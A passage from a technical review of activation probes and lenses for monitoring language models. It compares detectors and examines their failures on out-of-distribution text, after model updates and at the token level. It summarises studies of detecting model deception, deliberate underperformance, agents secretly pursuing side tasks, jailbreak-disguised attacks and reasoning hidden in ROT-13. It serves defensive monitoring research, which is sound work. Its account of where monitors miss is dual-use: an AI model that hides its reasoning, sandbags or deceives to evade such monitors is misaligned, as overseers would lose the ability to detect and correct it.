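| Embedding model with linear classifier | 94.3% | 92.5% | 83.6% |
| Recursive feature machine | 94.0% | 86.8% | 84.6% |
| Model's own yes-or-no answer | 93.0% | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| Word and word-pair frequencies | 88.3% | 86.5% | 85.6% |

The best probes came within 0.6, 1.2 and 3.3 points of the fine-tuned classifiers, without changing the language model. Some results come from different test sentences, so the researchers also trained the probes and the recursive feature machines on the same 1,000 sentences and tested them on the same 500. The probes scored higher in all twelve combinations of model and topic, by 4.3 points on average, but only five of the differences were statistically significant.

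Part of that lead may come from how the two methods combined layers. For the probes, a second classifier learned how much weight to give each layer. For the recursive feature machines, the researchers took a plain average over all layers, including any that carried little information about the topic. They also used the nonlinear predictor only to find directions, and scored new sentences by their similarity to those directions, so the result is not evidence against nonlinear lenses such as HatCat's.

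The probes also beat the models' own answers in all twelve combinations, by 6.1 points on average. The researchers conclude that the activations contain information that the model does not show in its response. That may be true, but the probes could learn the experts' criteria from 1,000 labelled sentences, while the model had only a definition in its prompt. With 100 labels, the probes matched or beat the model's answer in eight of the twelve combinations.

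The researchers put every sentence inside a prompt about the topic, usually with a definition, before they read the activations. In a test of seven such prompts on governance, the choice of prompt changed the accuracy of last-token probes by 3 to 5 points, and prompts with a definition generally did better than the bare sentence. A lens that monitors a model during normal use can't rely on such a prompt. Covering 8,000 concepts this way would require running the model 8,000 times on each text, which would remove the main advantage of lenses over prompting.

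### Linear relational concepts

Sakata and colleagues' method for hierarchies runs a linear map backwards. It closely follows the method in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Chanin, Hunter and Camburu, 2023), where a concept is a relation plus an object, such as "located in the country of" plus "France". The map approximates the object's vector as W × (subject vector) + b.

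W comes from derivatives, which measure how the object's vector would change if the subject's vector changed slightly. The researchers averaged them over 20 prompts per relation. The inverted map then gives the concept's direction:

v = W⁺ × (object vector − b)

W⁺ is a low-rank inverse, which leaves out the directions that W shrinks almost to zero. Suppose that W doubles the first number and multiplies the second by 0.01. An ordinary inverse would turn (1, 0.1) into (0.5, 10). If the 0.1 were noise, it would dominate the result. The low-rank inverse gives (0.5, 0).

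All the countries share one W, so each new country needs very few examples of its own. Chanin and colleagues tested the method on relations such as the country a city is in, using only facts the model answered correctly. They used the same two tests as Sakata and colleagues: picking the right concept and changing the model's answer.

| | Accuracy, Llama-2-7B | Outputs changed, Llama-2-7B | Accuracy, GPT-J | Outputs changed, GPT-J |
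|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear relational concept | 81% | 78% | 81% | 84% |
| Linear support vector machine | 73% | 69% | 75% | 76% |
| Average of examples | 70% | 55% | 73% | 56% |

These directions both detect and steer well, unlike the linear probe on AxBench. This may be because they come from the model's own computation rather than from labels alone. They suit the many ontology entries that complete a phrase like "a spaniel is a kind of". Deception is much harder to put in this form, because no single word in a deceptive email is the subject of the relation.

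### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Like the logit lens, it scores every token in the vocabulary, but it first corrects for the changes that later layers make. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in h would affect the last layer's vectors at the same token and all later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J per layer. The lens multiplies h by J and then by the model's output matrix.

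This gives each token its own direction, and the dot product of that direction with h measures how strongly the activations dispose the model to write the token, now or later. Applied to a single token, the method works like a linear lens built without labelled examples. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. The top token at several layers was "orange", which was in neither the instruction nor the output. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the method showed "secretly" and "trick".

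This is promising for deception, where confirmed positive examples are scarce. However, the basic version covers only concepts that fit in one token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. Anyone monitoring for deception would also have to choose which words to track, because "trick" and "secretly" have separate scores.

The Jacobian lens can also miss a concept that the model is using. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue a passage set in the past, the model chose a suitable word, but "past" never appeared among the lens's top tokens. It did appear when they asked the model when the events took place. A linear lens trained on labelled passages might detect the tense in both cases, because its training does not depend on whether the model is inclined to name the concept. None of the comparisons above included the Jacobian lens, so its accuracy on labelled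 text relative to the other detectors is unclear.

### Choosing a detector

The methods differ most in what they need for each new concept and in who decides which concepts they cover.

| | Needed for each new concept | Concepts covered |
|---|---|---|
| Linear lens | About 100 or more labelled texts | Any with good examples |
| Recursive feature machine | Up to 500 labelled texts | Any with good examples |
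| Linear relational concept | A few subjects and their object | Those that complete a relation |
| Sparse autoencoder | A name for an existing feature | Whatever the training finds |
| Jacobian lens | Nothing | Single tokens |
| Prompting | A definition | Any that people can describe |

A linear lens is usually the best choice for monitoring a long, fixed list of concepts while a model runs. It was as accurate as any other method on AxBench, and adding a concept doesn't require retraining the other lenses. Each extra lens adds one dot product per token, while a prompted judge must process the whole text again, though one prompt can cover several concepts. A difference in means is a sensible place to start, because it needs no training and steers the model better than a trained probe.

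Linear lenses lose most of their advantage when the task is to detect a few concepts in finished text. Prompting needs no labelled examples and did nearly as well on AxBench's balanced test. With a couple of thousand labelled sentences, a fine-tuned classifier is slightly more accurate than a probe. The embedding model in the Leiden study came close to a probe's accuracy without access to the monitored model's activations.

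Linear lenses are a poor way to discover concepts that nobody has listed. An autoencoder or the Jacobian lens can suggest candidates. People can then label the texts on which each candidate fires and train a linear lens on those labels. This would combine the autoencoder's wider coverage with the better accuracy of a supervised lens.

Every method that reads activations needs access to the model's internals. UC San Diego notes that researchers in the 512-concept study could not test their method on closed commercial models such as Claude. Outsiders monitoring those models have to use prompting or another text-based classifier.

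## Tests on text unlike the training text

Most of the scores so far are for held-out text. A lens can be far less accurate on out-of-distribution text. The usual cause is a spurious cue, something that went along with the concept in the training data but doesn't elsewhere. It might be a topic, a format, certain words or the style of the model that wrote the examples. Training on more varied text is the best remedy so far, but how much variety a lens needs depends on its concept.

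### A perfect score from the wrong cue

Suppose that someone trains a Deception lens on 50 deceptive sales emails and 50 honest encyclopedia entries, and keeps another 20 of each for the test. Suppose also that only two numbers in the activations matter. The first is 1 for deceptive text and 0 for honest text, and the second is 3 for an email and 0 for an encyclopedia entry. The difference in means is (1, 3), and the threshold halfway between the two groups is 5:

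| Text | Activations | Score | Lens fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive email | (1, 3) | 10 | Yes |
| Honest entry | (0, 0) | 0 | No |
| Honest email | (0, 3) | 9 | Yes |
| Deceptive entry | (1, 0) | 1 | No |

The lens classifies all 40 held-out texts correctly. On a new dataset of 20 deceptive and 20 honest sales emails, it labels all 40 as deceptive, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. It would misclassify every text in a dataset of honest emails and deceptive entries.

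The weights (1, 0) would classify all four kinds of text correctly, so the activations contain the information the lens needs. But the lens's own weights also classify the training data perfectly, so that data gives no reason to prefer (1, 0). Moving the threshold to 9.5 would correct the errors in this example, but probably not in practice, because real emails would also vary in the second number. Its weight is three times as large, so a difference of just over a third in that number would change the score more than deception does.

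The writing habits of the model that generates the texts can act as a cue in the same way, so the Toronto researchers caution that GPT-4o wrote all of theirs.

### Harmful requests and harmless lookalikes

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, caught probes relying on such cues. They trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions, using seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. On held-out requests, accuracy was at least 98.8%. They then tried three datasets that the probes had not seen:

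| New dataset | Contents | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Ordinary instructions | 79–95% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 0–31% |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 0.4–43% |

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so their figures are recall. The probes missed most of the requests they were supposed to catch.

A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored 84–100% on the same kind of held-out test. To see what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request and keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled 63–92% of these harmless requests as harmful. They also mislabelled 40–80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

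When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless requests, the probes' accuracy rose to 83–100%. Wang and colleagues took this as confirmation that the probes rely on phrasing. Accuracy may instead have risen because rephrasing made the harmless requests unfamiliar, since the probes labelled most unfamiliar requests as harmless even when they were harmful.

A small network with 100 hidden units did no better than a linear classifier on the requests with replaced words, so the hidden layers in HatCat's lenses are unlikely to solve this problem. But three of the models themselves, when asked directly, classified at least 96.5% of the requests in each dataset correctly. The probes probably failed because their training data had no harmless requests with the same form as harmful ones.

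### How many kinds of text a concept needs

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how the need for data varies between three concepts:

| Concept | What counts as positive | Test sets |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | A situation in which a lot could go wrong | 4, including medical records and software agents using tools |
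| Harmful | A reply that could hurt a person | 4, including everyday dilemmas and requests a model should refuse |
| Instruction | A reply that does what the user asked | 6, including needless refusals and answers to an earlier question |

The fourteen test sets contain 6,462 conversations. Four language models wrote the training conversations. Each probe trained on between 10 and 590 of them, with eight random draws for most training-set sizes. The main probes read layer 32 of Gemma 3 27B, a larger relative of HatCat's model. Checkervarty repeated the experiment on three smaller models.

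The generators used two kinds of prompt. General prompts gave only the concept and an example, while detailed prompts also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. The results from detailed prompts therefore apply to someone who already has a good idea of what text the monitor will process. Probes trained on real conversations from the test distributions reached an AUROC of about 0.98 for all three concepts, so the activations contained enough information to detect them.

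Most of the test sets for the concepts harmful and instruction pair two replies to the same prompt. In a dilemma about a friend's secret, for example, one reply might advise keeping it and the other using it for blackmail. A probe that only detects the topic does no better than chance on such pairs. If it gives one prompt 0.9 and another 0.2, the two harmful replies score 0.9 and 0.2, and so do the two harmless ones. Of the four comparisons between a harmful and a harmless reply, the harmful one scores higher in one, lower in one and the same in two, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Pairing doesn't remove cues in the replies themselves. In the test set on refusals, every harmless reply comes from a template, so a probe could do well just by detecting refusals.

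To compare the concepts, Checkervarty fitted a curve to each probe's AUROC as the number of training examples, n, increased:

AUROC = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k sets how steeply it rises. The half-gain size, m, is the number of examples at which the probe has made half of its total improvement, because the denominator is 2 when n = m. For instance, if L is 0.5, U is 0.9 and k is 1, a half-gain size of 22 gives an AUROC of 0.81 at 80 examples and 0.89 at 590, while a half-gain size of 164 gives 0.63 at 80 examples and 0.81 at 590.

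Those two half-gain sizes are the medians that Checkervarty found. The ranges below cover the four generators, with detailed prompts and Gemma 3 27B:

| | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median half-gain size | 22 | 22 | 164 |
| AUROC, 80 examples | 0.91–0.93 | 0.80–0.89 | 0.60–0.80 |
| AUROC, 590 examples | 0.93–0.95 | 0.86–0.91 | 0.71–0.93 |
| Examples until improvement levels off | 110–170 | 110–350 | 350 or more |

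The high-stakes and harmful probes were close to their best at 80 examples, while the instruction probes needed several times as many. With general prompts, the instruction probes averaged only 0.71 even at 590 examples. The concept and the test set explained 42–45% of the variation in half-gain size, compared with less than 10% for the choice of generator, model and prompt.

The number of conversation kinds, six for Instruction and four for the others, does not fully explain the gap. Checkervarty split the training data by kind and compared three probes on each test set: one trained on the same kind as the test set, one on the whole mixture, and one on everything except that kind. The transfer score is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others, so 0.5 means no transfer.

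| Median | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, own kind only | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Half-gain size, whole mixture | 8 | 18 | 117 |
| Improvement kept without own kind | 95% | 90% | 67% |
| Transfer score, generated text | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Transfer score, real text | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

A probe learns a single kind of instruction failure almost as easily as a single kind of high-stakes situation. But an example of a needless refusal does little to help it recognise an answer to the wrong question, so most of a mixed training set does little to help it learn any one kind of failure. Checkervarty attributes 79% of the gap in half-gain size on generated text, and 66% on real text, to this weak transfer between kinds.

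The transfer score T also gives a rough budget. If a concept has K kinds, a mixed training set needs about

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a set of one kind. The multiplier is 1 if everything transfers (T = 1) and K if nothing does (T = 0.5). For instruction on real text it is 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.41 = 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. On generated text the formula gives 3.0, while the measured multiplier was 6.3. Conversations from one generator probably resemble each other more than real ones do, so a transfer score on generated text tends to look too good.

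These results cover only three concepts, and the individual curve fits are imprecise, with about a third of the half-gain sizes having a 95% interval that spans more than a factor of ten. The figure of 80 examples also depends on the model. On two of the smaller models, the harmful probes were still improving at 590 examples, and on the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, the instruction probes barely learned anything. HatCat's 100 examples per lens may therefore be too few for a 4-billion-parameter model, even when a concept's kinds transfer well.

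More generated text doesn't always help. Training on real examples of the same kind as the test set raised AUROC to 0.99 or higher, but with generated examples of that kind it levelled off at 0.84–0.96. Removing the examples that a word-counting classifier classified most easily made no difference. Combining text from all four generators improved the high-stakes probes, didn't help the harmfulness probes and often made the instruction probes worse.

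### From role-play to other kinds of deception

Deception seems to be more like instruction than like high-stakes. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play scenarios that gave Llama-3.1-8B an opportunity to lie. After they removed ambiguous answers, they had 172 deceptive and 59 honest ones. They tested the probe in three other settings:

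| Setting | Trained on role-play | Trained on the setting itself |
|---|---|---|
| A trader reports on a trade based on inside information | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| The trader answers a direct question about it | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| The model underperforms on purpose, as instructed | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The probes in the last column used only the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations, so those components contained the information. Training on role-play had made the probe combine them badly.

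Yoo and Skapars then looked for a smaller set of components on which a probe trained on role-play would transfer. They added one component at a time, keeping whichever most improved the AUROC in the new setting. With about 15 components, the role-play probe reached 0.929 on the trader's report, and with about 14 it reached 0.832 on deliberate underperformance. This search needs labelled examples from the new setting, so it shows what is possible without being a practical method. Three simpler ways of choosing components failed:

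- **Most variance.** The components with the most variance did as well as the search only on the direct question, where transfer was already good.
- **Largest weights in the role-play probe.** These did about as well as the original probe, because the components it relied on were the ones that did not transfer.
- **Largest weights in a probe trained on the new setting.** These worked well on the trader's report but were worse than guessing on underperformance. A component may separate honest from deceptive answers in both settings but in opposite directions, in which case the weights from role-play would be wrong.

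GPT-5-mini did better at choosing components, without any data from the new settings. For each component, it described the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring role-play examples, then rated how useful that difference would be for detecting deception elsewhere. Using the 19 components with the top rating in two runs raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the trader's report, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on underperformance. One of these components separated denials from specific, incriminating details. GPT-5-mini gave a low rating to a component about medical leave and project updates, although the search had selected it for two settings. These results come from one layer of one model and one small training set.

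In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes for five kinds of truth (definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics) transferred well to each other. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. The researchers also told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement counted as a lie. A probe trained on those examples scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, well below chance.

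A single probe trained on all these kinds of lies together did well on each of them. But the probe had seen every kind in training, so its score is little evidence of how well it would detect a kind missing from the training data.

### How the training text is made

A probe's performance can depend more on how researchers elicit the training examples than on what the examples are about. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) placed the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest or to be deceptive, and trained probes to distinguish the two. They varied the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens across 2,000 probes for Gemma 2 9B. The pair of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts.

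With a standard pair of instructions, "Pretend you are an honest person" and its deceptive counterpart, the probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten test sets. The best single pair reached 0.721. Picking the best pair for each test set raised the mean to 0.797, but this overstates the method's performance because the researchers used the test scores to choose. The researchers recommend deciding which kinds of deception matter most and matching the probe to those. Earlier probes of this type often fired on fiction and role-play, which suggests that they detected invention in general.

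Who wrote the text may also matter. Off-policy text is text that the monitored model did not write, such as a lie written by another model. Kirch and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The impact of off-policy training data on probe generalisation*. Checkervarty summarises their results as showing that the effect of the generation method "varies greatly by behaviour" and is greatest for behaviours that depend on the intent behind a response. Deception is one of these, whereas Animal depends mostly on what the text is about. Kirch and colleagues also concluded that closing the gap between domains may require much more diverse training data.

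For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. They used equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples, and controlled for length and number of messages. Where they used lies that a model had written, they added off-policy examples so that a probe could not use authorship as a cue.

Many of their transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?":

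| Earlier answer | Reply "Yes" | Reply "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | Deceptive |
| Deceptive | Deceptive | Honest |

Neither the earlier answer nor the word "Yes" gives away the label. A probe has to use the relationship between them.

This variety helped the probes. On two collections of tasks where software agents secretly pursued a side task, they reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, slightly higher than the best text monitors given only the agents' actions (0.977 and 0.976). Accuracy improved as the training set grew. But the new probe design combines six layers and many tokens, so a linear lens at one layer may not do as well. The researchers also asked the agent a question after each action, such as whether it had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". This comparison isn't available to a lens applied only to ordinary text.

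### When the model changes

A lens can also fail because the model changes, even if the text stays the same. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two small chat models, updated the models in twelve ways, and retested the unchanged probes on the same held-out text. The 2,520 results cover four concepts and six layers. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, and QLoRA applies LoRA fine-tuning to a quantized model.

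| Update | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 2% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 54% | 14% |

Large drops occurred in 57% of the results for private information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests that a model should refuse. Two of the three kinds of LoRA training did not involve private information, so a lens can perform worse even after an update unrelated to its concept.

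Fine-tuning usually moved the information without destroying it, because probes that Duan retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the loss. There is also a repair that needs no labels. Duan ran the same texts through the old and new models and fitted a matrix A that converts the new activations into the old ones. The original lens then computes

w·(A h) + b

where h is the new activation vector. If an update had merely swapped the first two numbers in every vector, A would swap them back. This repaired all 111 stale results in a targeted test. The criterion for a repair was lenient (recovering half the loss was enough), but the best repaired probes for private information and harmful requests were about as good as the originals.

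Turning a pretrained model into a chat model is a much larger change than the updates in this study, so HatCat's lenses would probably need retraining or a similar repair to work on the chat version of Gemma 3 4B.

### A test for one concept

Someone who wants to know whether a lens works should begin by listing the kinds of text in which the concept occurs, and then the texts most likely to fool the lens:

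| | Deception | Animal |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of text | Lies under pressure, denials of secret knowledge, sycophantic agreement, concealed wrongdoing, deliberate underperformance | Stories, news, veterinary notes and chats about mammals, birds, fish and insects |
| Near-miss negatives | Honest mistakes, fiction, news about fraud, open refusals to reveal a secret | Computer mice, Jaguar cars, teams named after animals, texts about plants |

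Tests of the Deception lens could start with *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), which has separate test sets for four kinds of lie. In one set, a model trained to keep a user's gender secret denies knowing it.

For each kind of text, the tester should collect about 100 positive examples, which is enough to measure recall to within about 10 percentage points. At least some should come from people or from the monitored model. For Deception, every deceptive reply should have an honest reply to the same prompt. For Animal, the negatives should include texts of the same genre, such as a news story about a car to match one about a horse. Adding more ordinary negatives does not replace these matched examples. When Tyagi and Heimersheim trained spam probes on all their ordinary emails, recall on text messages fell by 0.03 to 0.06 compared with balanced training.

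The next step is to train the lens on every kind of text except one, test it on the missing kind, and repeat this for each kind. These scores estimate how well the lens will do on a kind nobody anticipated. The lens for actual use should be trained on all the kinds, with separate examples kept for its final test. A word-counting classifier should be run on the same tests to show how much of each score comes from vocabulary.

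The main score to report is recall on each kind of text at a fixed false-positive rate on ordinary text, such as 1%. A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many cases at that rate. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on text from GPT-4o and tested them on six outside datasets. Their best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development data from those sources. In the final test, at a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. In Duan's study, the median AUROC for high-stakes probes fell by 0.014 after updates, while recall at the same false-positive rate fell by 0.117.

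An average over all kinds can be just as misleading. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest linear probe had these error rates:

| Test text | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | False alarms | 1% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarms | 11% |
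| Short attack requests | Misses | 14% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Misses | 63% |
| Attacks disguised with known jailbreaks | Misses | 70% |

Very long conversations caused further problems. Kramár and colleagues set the threshold on different text from the final test, and a tester should do the same. They also gave false alarms on ordinary requests 25 times the weight of those on harmless security questions, because such questions are much rarer in practice. A combined rate weighted this way can hide frequent false alarms on near misses like these questions, so a tester should also report their false-positive rate separately. Confirming a rate below 1% on ordinary text takes at least 299 texts with no false alarms, and many more if there are a few.

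Anyone who fine-tunes the model should repeat the final test, starting with the concepts that matter most. Nobody could do all this by hand for 7,947 lenses, but the transfer score can screen a large pack with little effort, since it needs only generated text sorted by kind. A low score is a good reason to collect more varied examples, but a high score is less informative because generated text tends to make transfer look better than it is.

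## Reading lenses token by token

Most of the tests so far produced one score for each finished text. A monitor has to work while the model is still generating text, so it applies the lens at every token. A 500-token answer produces 500 scores, and someone has to decide which patterns of scores count as a detection.

### What changes at each token

The activation vector at a token depends only on the text up to and including that token. In "Jake promised to pay her back and never meant to", a Deception lens should score low at "back", because nothing up to that point suggests a lie. The score should rise only over "never meant to". The first few words of most sentences are ambiguous in this way, so a low score there isn't necessarily a mistake.

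This complicates training, because labels usually cover whole texts. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained linear probes at Anthropic to detect conversations in which a model gives out harmful information, for example about chemical weapons. If they had labelled every token of a harmful conversation as harmful, training would have penalised low scores on a harmless opening. They instead used a loss that gives most weight to the highest-scoring parts of the text, so the probe can score the opening low without penalty.

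A last-token lens has a different problem, because it was trained only on the ends of passages, often on full stops, and activations in the middle of a sentence may look quite different. In the earlier example from *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, scoring every token with last-token directions lowered AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10. The researchers did not fit any directions to all token positions, and a lens trained that way might not have this problem.

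The threshold also needs to change. Suppose that a lens has a false-positive rate of 1% on whole passages, and that a monitor fires if any token in a 500-token answer exceeds the same threshold. If each token had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the monitor would fire on

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%

of harmless answers. Neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context, so false alarms tend to come in clusters. If the answer behaved like 25 independent blocks of 20 tokens, the rate would be 22%, which is still far too high. It's safer to choose the threshold on whole answers of realistic length, using the same rule for combining scores as the monitor will use. This matters even more for a pack of thousands of lenses, since each lens adds its own false alarms.

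### Combining the scores

Consider a lens whose totals (w·h + b, before the sigmoid) over eight tokens are:

- Text A: −2, −2, −1, 2, 3, 2, −1, −2
- Text B: −2, −2, −2, 3, −2, −2, −2, −2

Text A contains the concept in its middle three words. Text B does not contain it, but the lens wrongly gives one word a high score. The long version of A adds 992 ordinary tokens that each score −2. With a threshold of zero, a good rule would fire on A and its long version but not on B.

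| | Text A | Text B | Long version of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.1 | −1.4 | −2.0 |
| Maximum | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Highest three-token moving average | 2.3 | −0.3 | 2.3 |
| Softmax-weighted mean | 2.5 | 2.8 | −1.1 |

The softmax-weighted mean gives a token with total z a weight proportional to e^z, so a token at 3 counts about 148 times as much as one at −2. In a short text, the mean therefore behaves much like the maximum and scores B higher than A. In the long text, the 992 ordinary tokens together outweigh the three that matter.

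Only the moving average classifies all three texts correctly, but this result depends on the window length. An eight-token window would give A a score of −0.1, and a three-token window would miss a concept that appears in only one token.

McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules for detecting high-stakes situations with Llama-3.3-70B. The mean, the softmax-weighted mean and an attention probe did best, with only small differences between them, and the last token did worst. An attention probe learns a second set of weights that determines how much each token counts. In one request, "jammer" had the highest score for the concept, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and wrongly classified the request as low-stakes. The probe also flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed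 "emergency".

Such spikes are a serious problem in specialist fields, where harmless and harmful requests use the same vocabulary. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce them by requiring more evidence. They averaged the totals over every window of 16 tokens, then took the mean of the eight highest averages. During training, they also penalised uneven scores on harmless conversations. On long conversations about biological weapons, the method improved the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate by about 36% relative to strong earlier probes that also score text as it appears. On general high-stakes texts, which averaged about 300 tokens, it was barely better than Anthropic's method.

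The windows overlap, so one extreme enough token can still raise all eight. If a token scores 50 and its neighbours score −2, each window that contains it averages 1.25. So the rule protects against moderate spikes much better than against extreme ones.

### The Toronto stories

Abdelwahab and colleagues tested whether their lenses could follow a concept through a longer text. For each of their four concepts, GPT-4o wrote 50 stories of 32 sentences. It first wrote three ten-sentence paragraphs without the concept, then added two sentences to link them, which it was told should make the concept obvious without naming it. GPT-4o also labelled each sentence separately, and the researchers kept only the stories in which the concept appeared only in the two linking sentences.

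The researchers ran the stories through seven models and took a reading at the end of each word. With last-token lenses, the average score rose above 0.5 in the linking sentences and fell below it in the paragraphs. Scores varied more at the beginnings of sentences, as the researchers had expected. In one example, a sentence implied ambition in one part and investigation in another, and the lens for each concept responded to the part that implied it.

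The researchers also tried lenses trained on averaged activations, applying them to the average of all the tokens so far. These scores lost the pattern. The total of a linear lens on averaged activations is the average of its totals, so it's easy to see why. Suppose that the totals are 3 in a linking sentence and −2 elsewhere, and that all sentences are equally long. After the first link, which is sentence 11, the cumulative total is

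(3 − 10 × 2) / 11 = −1.5

The score rises only from 0.12 to 0.18. After the second link, sentence 22, the total is −1.5 again.

Abdelwahab and colleagues see this failure as evidence that models do more than average the words. It's weak evidence, because the cumulative mean would dilute a good signal just as much as a bad one. A fairer comparison would average the word scores from layer 0 over only the last 15 words or so. If that average also rose in the linking sentences, vocabulary alone could explain the pattern.

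The published curves also make the lenses look steadier than they may be on a single story. Each point is an average over the stories, smoothed over ten words. If a lens scored 0.8 at a word position in 30 stories and 0.1 in the other 20, the average would be 0.52, even though the lens had missed the concept in 20 stories. The researchers also used the same stories to choose the layer that tracked each concept best. In Llama-3-8B, these were layer 13 for ambition, 31 for investigation, 7 for democracy and 10 for envy. Testing those layers on new stories would show how much of the pattern remains.

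It would also be useful to run the ambition lens on the envy stories as a control. The linking sentences differ from the paragraphs in other ways, since GPT-4o added them later and made them eventful. If the ambition lens's score also rose in links about envy, the lens would be detecting something more general than ambition.

### Text that the model writes

GPT-4o wrote the stories, and the seven models only read them. A transformer computes the same activations for a text whether it wrote the text or received it. But when a model writes, each word depends on its own activations, which may contain information about what it will write next. Halfway through one of GPT-4o's sentences, Llama might have been about to continue quite differently. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the lenses would follow a model's own writing.

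In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested probes on models' own answers, aiming to detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details as a model writes them. They asked models for long, detailed answers on subjects such as science, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each detail and labelled it as supported or not.

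This produces labels for individual tokens, but even those can be too coarse. If a model writes "born in 2002" and only the year is wrong, the error may lie in the final token, "02". The researchers therefore first trained the probe on every token, with ten times as much weight on tokens inside a labelled detail, then gradually switched to a loss that uses only the highest-scoring token in each detail. They used the same maximum to score details in the test, so a single high-scoring token is the intended result here.

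| Linear probes on long answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Recall at a 10% false-positive rate | 59% | 65% |

The probes did about as well on medical questions, which were not in the training data. Semantic entropy, which generates several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, had AUROCs of only 0.72 and 0.71 on the main test, although it takes far more computation. Probes trained on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. When tested on short answers, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below those trained on short ones.

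These probes are useful, but they would raise many false alarms. If one detail in twenty were invented, only a quarter of the details flagged by the larger model's probe would be invented ones. Errors in the labels may explain some of these false alarms. When the researchers planted false details in Wikipedia passages, their labelling method caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them.

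Obeso and colleagues also used probes to stop a model mid-answer. If the probe's score on any token exceeded a threshold, the system replaced the answer with an admission that the model didn't know. These probes came with small changes to the model's weights, which made them more accurate than linear probes. Without the monitor, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of a set of difficult factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lowering the threshold made the remaining answers more reliable, but reducing invented answers meaningfully also removed about half of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss too large for practical use.

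A lens might be most valuable when people cannot read what the model writes. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and its final answers in English. They asked it 50 questions about the capital of the state where a famous person was born or died. One question described the person only as the first American woman in space, so the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California.

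For each person or state, the researchers made a concept direction by giving the model the name in ordinary English, copying the activations at its last token and subtracting the activations for random words. They then measured the cosine between this direction and the activations at every token of the encoded reasoning. The cosine peaked where the reasoning discussed the concept, most clearly around layer 20. The cipher turns "Sally Ride" into "Fnyyl Evqr", so a classifier that had learned only the English spelling would not have detected the name.

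This is encouraging for monitoring unreadable reasoning, but the demonstration is small. Fang and Marks knew which name to look for in each question, and they measured similarities without setting a threshold or counting false alarms. They also caution that their light fine-tuning may have left most of the original model's activation space intact. A model that developed its own code during reinforcement learning might represent concepts in ways that are harder to detect.

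### Very long prompts to Gemini

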